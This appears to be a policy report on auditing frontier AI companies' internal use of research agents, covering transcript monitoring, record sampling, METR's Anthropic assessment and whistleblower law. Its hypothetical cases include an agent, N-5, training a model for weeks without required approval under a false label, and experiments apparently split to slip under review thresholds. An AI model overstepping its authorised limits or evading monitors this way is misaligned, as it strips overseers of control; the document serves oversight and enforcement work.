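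GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that outsiders can't yet judge how well the monitoring works. Companies test it with invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard flagged ones, and it doesn't publish how often they reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees flag, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor. A regulator could also run its own test by planting transcripts in which an agent designs an experiment and counting how many the company's classifier finds.

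Storing transcripts is cheap, but having a model read them all is expensive. In the earlier example, Norvane's researchers used $876 million worth of agents a year. If a smaller model could read the transcripts for a tenth of what it cost to produce them, reading them all once would add about $88 million. Reading a random 1 percent would cost less than $1 million and would be enough to estimate how many experiments agents designed, though it would probably miss a small secret project. Keeping the rest lets the inspector go back to January's transcripts if a tip arrives in September. *The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory* makes a similar argument about security, because a newly discovered software flaw may already have affected old work.

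Companies have other reasons to hesitate to keep a complete archive. It would hold their best research ideas in one place, where a thief could take them all, and it could be used against them in court. *Everything is recorded now*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that people at large companies ask "have you ever been sued before?" when someone suggests that they record more of their work.

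Employees have a different objection, which is privacy. Someone might ask an agent about an illness or draft a complaint about a manager in the same window they use for code. Tech Policy Press' *We can't monitor AI agents at scale* argues that any shared format for agent records should settle from the start what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. Chan and colleagues note that constant monitoring is feasible for agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. A reasonable compromise would be to log everything agents do but not monitor employees' screens. The logs would still contain the instructions people gave the agents, so a regulator would also need rules against using them to judge staff performance.

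Exempting private conversations would make logging easier to accept, but it would also give people a way to hide prohibited work. a16z expects companies to exempt sensitive legal and personnel discussions, and expects people to abuse the exemption. Norvane could label a prohibited project "legal advice". Lawyers have no reason to train models, so to guard against this, it would be enough for an inspector to check whether any exempt conversation had been used to launch jobs on the cluster, without reading the conversations.

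### Telling direction from a signature

Norvane reported that people approved 570 changes to N-6's training pipeline based on an AI-written summary. If one engineer gave 400 of those approvals in an eight-hour day without a break, they would have had an average of 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to read a summary, but it is seldom enough to understand a change to a frontier model's training.

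The average can also mislead. If 350 of the changes were trivial and took 20 seconds each, the engineer had more than seven minutes for each of the other 50. An inspector should compare the time spent on each change with its length and importance. If a one-word correction and a new training method each got about 72 seconds, the engineer was probably not reviewing either.

The reviewing engineer's actions are better evidence than the time the review took. An inspector can count how often the engineer rejected a change, asked a question about it or sent the agent back with different instructions. A low count doesn't prove neglect, because better agents need less help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up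 from 13 percent in March.

Where people intervene is more informative. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of the AI's answers, and that within the same kind of task they did so more often when the request required more expertise. Similarly, a person who is really directing research should ask more questions about a risky experiment than about a routine one. If the head of training questioned the colours in a chart but never the choice of experiment, Norvane would struggle to argue that a person was in charge.

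The questionnaire that Chan and colleagues would attach to major decisions could add the signatory's own account of how crucial AI was, whether it raised any risks that changed the outcome, and how people oversaw it. Two honest people might rate the same involvement differently, and someone who wants credit for a decision has a reason to play down the AI's part. A busy executive might also have N-5 fill in the form. The answers don't show whether the decision was good, so heavy use of AI could mean bad advice rather than faster progress.

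An inspector can check the answers against the transcripts. If the head of training wrote that AI "provided some analysis", but the approved plan matched N-5's recommendation word for word, the answer was misleading. The inspector could also ask the head of training to explain in person why the team rejected the other ten causes, which would be harder to prepare for. Even so, inspectors may disagree about what they find. METR had extensive access when it assessed acceleration at Anthropic, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

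### AI-written papers and reports

Software can also estimate whether AI wrote research papers and internal reports, but error rates in detecting AI writing vary widely. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of them as AI-written. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues gave 300 articles to five people who often used AI for writing, and the group's majority verdict was wrong about only one. Many AI researchers are not native English speakers, so an inspector would need to measure the false positive rate on older reports by Norvane's own staff, as with code.

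In November 2025, the detection company Pangram tested the 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and classified about 1 percent as fully AI-generated. Such a classification is poor evidence of who did the research, because a person and N-5 can each write up experiments the other designed.

Pangram also classified 21 percent of the 75,800 peer reviews as fully AI-generated. AI-written text matters more in a review, because a review is supposed to contain the reviewer's own judgment. An inspector could run the same test on the comments Norvane's staff write when approving changes. If AI wrote most of one engineer's comments, that engineer's reviews may have been a formality, although some people form their own opinion and ask an AI to phrase it.

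### Models trained on another model's output

A model trained on another model's text can pick up traces of it. If the text has a watermark, the new model becomes slightly more likely to produce the same hidden pattern of words, and an inspector with the secret key can test for this. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta tried this in 2024 by fine-tuning a small model, which means training a finished model further. With access to the model's parameters, they could detect the watermark even when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning text contained it. The probability of such a strong result by chance was below one in 100,000. The trace would probably be much weaker in a flagship model if the watermarked text was a tiny part of its training data.

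Without a watermark, the evidence is less reliable. Somin Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of several known models had taught a smaller one. Shared phrases were little help in identifying the teacher, but the smaller model tended to copy its teacher's grammatical patterns. At Norvane, this method might not distinguish N-4 from N-5, since the same company trained both and their styles may be very similar.

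Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting point, so it would be little use to an inspector examining a new model that Norvane had trained from scratch. The inspector would first have to ask how the models are related, which is one of the questions Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer.

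None of these traces can separate permitted from prohibited uses of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated. Developers routinely train models on such data. A Norvane researcher might design a set of mathematics problems and have N-5 write a million of them. Or N-5 might itself decide that N-6 needed the problems, write them, test them and add them to N-6's training data. N-6 could end up with the same trace in both cases, and only the transcripts and approval records would show who made the decision.

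A trace is more useful for catching a false statement about which models a company used. N-4 is public and its text is all over the internet, so N-6 could have picked it up from ordinary web pages. N-5 has never been released, so its text would almost certainly have come from inside Norvane. If Norvane had left N-5 off its list of models, finding N-5's watermark in N-6 would be strong evidence of the omission. But the inspector would need the watermark's secret key, which Norvane would hardly hand over for a model it was hiding.

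## Auditing internal use on site

Norvane could easily ignore an outsider who asked for N-5's watermark key, but it would find it harder to refuse an on-site inspector who had a legal right to the key and could use it to test N-6 the same afternoon. Inspectors can also question the people who did the research and test the company's controls themselves.

No law yet forbids research automation, so nobody has audited a frontier developer for breaking one. The closest precedent is METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The assessment measured how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and did not test whether the company had obeyed any prohibition.

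### Levels of access and assurance

What an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see and how much they must take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level.

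Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best that anyone was doing in January 2026. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them less reliant on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. This is a problem for a regulator enforcing a ban, because a ban gives companies a reason to deceive, and the only level designed to rule out deception still needs research.

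METR's access at Anthropic has widened considerably in a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report and some other materials. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Сизов's Ukrainian account, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information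 with them as they would with colleagues.

| Access | Example | What an inspector at Norvane could check |
|---|---|---|
| The published report | Any member of the public | Whether the figures agree with one another |
| Private drafts and supporting documents | METR's 2025 review | Whether the public version omits something important |
| Internal data and interviews on request | METR's acceleration assessment | Whether the figures match the data Norvane agrees to share |
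| Staff-like access | METR's team of six | Whether those data match what staff use and discuss every day |
| Access the company can't lawfully refuse | Bank examiners | Whether anything exists that most staff never see |

Evaluators with staff-like access can see only about as much as the staff can. If Norvane hid a prohibited project from 900 of its 1,000 researchers, an evaluator with an ordinary researcher's account would probably miss it too. But Norvane would have to keep the secret from people who use the same cluster, read the same internal channels and wonder where their colleagues have gone.

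### From scope to records

Suppose a law requires a person to read the plan before an agent starts any experiment of more than 2,000 chip-hours, and forbids splitting an experiment to stay under the limit. An auditor arrives at Norvane in April 2027 to check whether it complied in the first quarter.

The auditor first sets the scope of the audit, which covers the rule, period, models and sites to be examined. A narrow scope can make an audit worthless. An audit covering only the models Norvane sells, for example, would miss N-5. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and widen the scope in response to what they find, instead of validating what the company has selected.

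Next, the auditor needs accounts that can read, but not change, the job scheduler, the experiment tracker, the codebase and the agent logs. On the first day, the auditor should take a fingerprint of each set of records, so that Norvane can't edit them undetected once it knows what the auditor is interested in.

Interviews come early because the auditor has to learn what the records mean. At one company "evaluation" might refer only to safety tests, and at another to any run that doesn't produce a finished model. Picking interviewees from the scheduler's list of accounts is better than accepting names from management. The auditor should interview them without a manager present and ask several of them separately who decided which experiments to run. People also remember things nobody logged. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments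 because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more.

The auditor can then look for patterns across all the records before reading any of them closely, perhaps starting with the size of the experiments. If 60 of Norvane's experiments used between 1,900 and 2,000 chip-hours, and only five used between 2,000 and 2,100, somebody, or N-5 itself, is probably splitting work to avoid review.

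### How many records to read

Norvane ran 12,400 experiments in the quarter, too many to read closely, so the auditor reads a random sample. Let p be the share of records that are violations and n the number the auditor reads. Each record has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, and all n are clean with a probability of (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

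As with the re-run inference jobs, a sample of 300 records has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation if 1 percent of the records are violations. If only 0.1 percent are, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the auditor needs about 3,000 records to reach 95 percent. The sample size needed for 95 percent is roughly 3 divided by the proportion of records that are violations. The total number of experiments hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 300 records would work about as well at a company that ran a million experiments.

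The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If half of the violations look innocent in the records, for example because someone approved a plan without reading it, then checking 300 records gives a 78 percent chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 600 to restore the original chance. Time also limits how many records the auditor can check. At half an hour per experiment, 300 records take 150 hours and 3,000 take 1,500. METR's whole assessment of Anthropic used around 1,100 hours of staff time, assuming a 40-hour week.

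If an auditor reads 300 randomly sampled records and finds no violations, the share of violations is probably below 1 percent, which at Norvane could still be more than 100 experiments. Random sampling is also a poor way to catch a single serious violation. To have a 95 percent chance of picking one particular experiment out of 12,400, the auditor would have to read 11,780 of them. It makes more sense to read every experiment above a certain size and sample the rest.

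All of this fails if Norvane controls the list from which the auditor draws the sample, because p is the share of violations among the listed experiments, not among all the experiments the company ran. Suppose 124 of the 12,400 experiments broke the rule. If Norvane leaves all 124 off the list, p is zero and the auditor will find nothing, however many records they read. Even if Norvane removes only 112 and overlooks 12, a sample of 300 has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. The auditor would then probably find no violations, and a correct calculation would make that look like strong evidence of compliance.

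Financial auditors deal with this by testing in both directions. They pick entries from the books and look for the goods in the warehouse, then pick goods in the warehouse and look for them in the books. At Norvane, the auditor could pick a chip and an hour at random and ask what job the chip was running, who or what started it, and where its record is. The hidden group of 100 researchers in the compute example used 0.44 percent of the chip-hours, so a random sample of about 680 chip-hours would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of theirs. This works only if Norvane cannot pass off a false record as a real one and the auditor has a trustworthy list of chips, though chips are at least much harder to leave off a list than experiments.

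The auditor should draw the numbers only after Norvane has handed over the list. If a chosen record is missing, as any agent log from 4 to 6 February would be, the auditor should count it as unexplained and not replace it.

### Tests, corrections and publication

Records cover past activity, so the auditor also tests whether the controls work now. The simplest test is to have N-5 request an experiment of 3,000 chip-hours and see whether it starts without a person's approval. A harder test is to attack the controls. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. An auditor with a legal mandate could return and repeat the attack.

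Norvane then reads the auditor's draft. The company might, for instance, produce meeting minutes showing that a person approved 20 of the experiments in question. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, while protecting the conclusions from undue influence. One way to separate corrections from undue influence is to record every change the company requests, along with the auditor's answer, and give the regulator the list.

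The full report would go to the regulator and Norvane's board, and a shorter version to the public. Both should state the conditions under which the findings hold. N-5's chip-hour limit rose on 1 March, so a finding about it from the end of February would have been out of date the next day. Brundage and colleagues want such findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They propose combining periodic audits with reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

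### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to go public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

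METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list, quoted by Mowshowitz, also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR thought it got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

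Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. All figures below are multiples of the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, in METR's main analysis |
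| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same approach with different analytical choices |
| 1.4 | Benchmark scores of models from all developers |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR) | Overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted |

The benchmark figures come from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score. METR plotted each model's score against a date and compared the slope of the line before and after October 2025. For a model that never went on sale, METR used the day most Anthropic employees could first use it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread with redrawn versions of METR's graph, gives the later slope as 29 points a year. An increase by a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

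The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it includes the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR gets a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, when it changes its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. Any index depends on an assumption about how much harder the hardest tasks are than the middling ones, and the larger the assumed difference, the faster recent models seem to have improved. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

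METR gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the figure for Anthropic alone the better guide. A regulator with a legal limit of, say, 1.5 would need to know which explanation was right, and METR could not determine that.

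### What the unreleased models added

METR could include models that outsiders had never seen. Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier. These models also made a single jump at Mythos Preview a less likely explanation, because if there had only been a jump, later models would have followed a line as shallow as the old one.

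dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well, so the graph doesn't rule out something in between. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, each pair is weaker evidence of a trend than two separately trained models would be.

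METR listed an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic, which would lower the baseline, among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### How much of the gain came from AI

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would now be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one of the researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

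After the assessment came out, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The faster progress that Epoch AI found in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, came mainly from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. The comparison casts doubt on METR's estimate because OpenAI's faster pace lasted, which suggests that a new training method can sustain such a pace without much help from agents.

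METR had the data to examine this, including measurements from reinforcement learning and the training compute in each area. But Anthropic's redactions, which METR says were meant to avoid helping other developers, keep readers from judging how much the objection weakens the 80 percent figure. Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff did not expect substantial acceleration, so they were at least not looking for a dramatic result.

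Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own speed-up. In informal polls using emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, argues that the figure is still compatible with a doubling of progress.

Cotra argues that models improve through more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of research labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because good ideas also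 become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The match with 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and a different assumption about the importance of compute would change it a lot. The programmers in METR's trial also got self-assessments like these wrong.

### Why this was not a compliance audit

METR had no rule to enforce, and almost nothing in its conclusions would settle whether a company had broken one. Its central estimate would be relevant to a limit on acceleration, but the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether Anthropic had exceeded most such limits. To check a rule on human control, METR would have had to examine individual decisions. It also published no figures for AI's share of the individual stages of training.

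One finding is more relevant to a ban on fully autonomous research. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". But this finding is about what AI can do, and an inspector would also need to know what Anthropic had let it try.

Midway through METR's voluntary study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The cancellation was disappointing, and METR reported it. Under a ban, however, this check would be the most important part of an inspection, and the other checks would pose little risk to a company that could cancel it.

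### Who the auditors depend on

METR takes no payment for these assessments and is funded by donations, so Anthropic could not threaten to withhold a fee. METR did receive free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It has also received access and similar credits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

People move between these organisations too. One member of the assessment team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period before anyone moves between industry and an audit role. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to supervise the auditors. That body would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of listed American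 companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy that has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. A regulator might consider that partnership disqualifying.

Even an unpaid auditor depends on companies for access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, but an organisation that only evaluates frontier models has a lot to lose if companies shut it out. Mandatory access would remove most of that pressure. It would also apply to companies that never invite auditors, which are the ones a ban most needs to cover. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors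 or evaluators, but under a pledge, companies can still negotiate what the auditor sees. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Access is of little use without people who understand the material. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Few people have that expertise, and frontier developers can pay them far more than a regulator or charity can. METR also works with the British AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a government seeking a second opinion might be asking the same small group. More auditors would help, but Brundage and colleagues warn that rapid growth could turn audits into superficial checklist exercises.

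### Inspectors who stay

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements put reviewers on site, but METR doesn't have the same power to demand information. American bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't lawfully refuse to show them its books. The evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would also work for the government.

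A permanent presence has advantages for enforcing a rule on research automation. METR saw eleven weeks of a company whose practices change monthly. A resident auditor at Norvane would have noticed when N-5's limit went up and could have asked about it that same week. A resident can also check a random chip-hour on any day of the year, which makes it much harder for the company to tidy up beforehand.

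The main danger is that inspectors come to see things as the company does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one person he interviewed reported seeing this happen within three weeks of starting the job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them to another site after at most seven years.

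Seven years is far too long for an inspector to stay at an AI company, which could offer them a job within months. A regulator could rotate inspectors every year and bar them from working for the company afterwards, but both measures would make it harder to recruit from an already small pool. Each new inspector would also need weeks to learn how the company labels its compute jobs and who decides what. Still, if a resident inspector stays long enough to become familiar to staff, a worried engineer can talk to them over lunch without first filing a complaint.

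## Hearing from employees who see a violation

An engineer can tell an inspector things that no record contains, such as whether an act was deliberate. Norvane's agent logs for 4 to 6 February are missing, and the gap looks the same whether a disk failed or a manager told someone to delete them. If a manager did, the person who got the instruction knows. The difference can decide a criminal case, because prosecutors usually have to prove that an executive acted knowingly.

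Employees also know about undeclared projects and false paperwork. If Norvane recorded its hidden group's work as customer service, any of the 100 researchers in the group could explain the deception in a sentence. A tip also makes searching much easier. A random sample would probably miss a single prohibited experiment, but an auditor who knows its job number can start with that job. The inspector still has to prove the violation from records, since an employee may have misunderstood or refuse to testify.

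### Whom the law protects

Suppose a law forbids companies from letting AI agents train a new model unless a person approves each stage. An engineer who maintains Norvane's job scheduler finds that the agent N-5 has been training a model for three weeks without any approvals, under the label "customer service". The new model has harmed no one. Existing law gives the engineer incomplete protection for reporting the violation.

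The whistleblower chapter of *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who looks after a scheduler probably doesn't qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

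A colleague on Norvane's safety team would qualify, but would need reasonable cause to believe either that the programme posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that Norvane had broken SB 53. The first is hard to argue about a model that has done nothing yet. The second is more promising because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Norvane had promised in its framework that humans would approve training runs, the secret programme would break SB 53 as well as the ban.

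An older California law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, helps the engineer more. SB 53 leaves it intact, and it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to a government agency or a superior. The breach need not involve a catastrophe, and the employee need not hold a particular job. But the law would do little for the engineer if the limit were only a voluntary pledge. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception. In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe as well as illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

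The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects nearly anyone who reports a breach of EU law that they learned of through work, including contractors, shareholders and unpaid trainees. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2025), this protection fully applies to reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026.

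The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, open since November 2025, lets people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models send anonymous reports and documents to the EU's AI Office. The office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who is answering. However, the AI Act doesn't prohibit research automation, so the engineer would have to point to some other breach, such as a Model Report that misdescribed how Norvane used N-5. An engineer in San Francisco could also write to the AI Office, but would have to rely on American law if Norvane fired them.

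The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill proposed in the U.S. Senate, would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation if they report a breach of federal law in AI development, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

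The engineer could report the programme without showing any danger if Congress had passed the ban, but if California had passed it, the report would have to fit the clause on dangers. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that this clause makes a whistleblower prove both that there is a danger and that the company responded inadequately, so Norvane could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic. They want Congress to delete that wording and to cover breaches of state AI laws.

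| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, whistleblower chapter | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Probably not |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A suspected breach of law | Yes, if the limit is a law |
| EU directive | Nearly anyone who learns of it through work | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, and of the AI Act | Only in the EU, and only if the programme also breaks EU law |
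| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law, unaddressed dangers, security weaknesses | Yes under a federal ban, doubtful under a state one |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

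Protection also depends on whom the engineer tells. SB 53's chapter covers disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports on internal use. The federal bill would add members of Congress and any regulatory or law enforcement agency. Neither list includes private evaluators such as METR, so an engineer who described the programme to one of them would have much less protection than one who told a federal inspector.

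### Disputes over speech at AI companies

In 2024 OpenAI wanted departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and independent experts. A ban would address part of their complaint, because the engineer at Norvane could at least name a law that the company had broken.

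OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published a full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates on any investigation. Every quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. But if an engineer doesn't know which executive approved a secret programme, and so can't accuse them, that executive may receive the report.

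OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September 2026, which bears directly on outside inspection. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for METR while it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was the manner of these conversations, although talking to METR was part of the job. Mikita Balesni, who had co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors* with Stix and colleagues, reported being told that OpenAI objected to too much contact with outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the third, Jasmine Wang, admitted opening an executive's email by accident but had reported it within minutes.

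OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but it gave few details. Koch, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that OpenAI signed the White House accord on outside auditors two days before the firings.

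Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the researchers' former colleagues may not be able to either, which is enough to make people careful. The three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Later in October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study in which AI workers feared for their reputations and kept quiet about safety concerns even in meetings, where speaking up is much less risky than calling a regulator.

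No employee appears to have publicly exposed a secret programme to automate research. The public has learned about internal use of AI mainly from the companies, their evaluators and accidents such as the leak about Mythos Preview.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

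These are shares of detected frauds only. In a 2023 paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Combining the two results suggests that employees expose around 6 percent of all frauds, although the studies used different methods and samples. A regulator should therefore treat the absence of tips as very weak evidence that a company is obeying the rule.

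Rewards seem to make employees more likely to report violations. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In the 2010 study, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, much of which the law covers, and 14 percent in industries where such lawsuits were not available. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes about 70 percent of the government's civil fraud recoveries from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion, to whistleblowers. The firm represents whistleblowers, but its figure comes from Justice Department statistics.

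The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Some of their tips were clearly valuable, but many of the same people might have come forward without a reward. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) offer better evidence. They found that stronger financial incentives were associated with more whistleblower lawsuits and a larger share of them settling, so the extra money did not merely attract weak claims.

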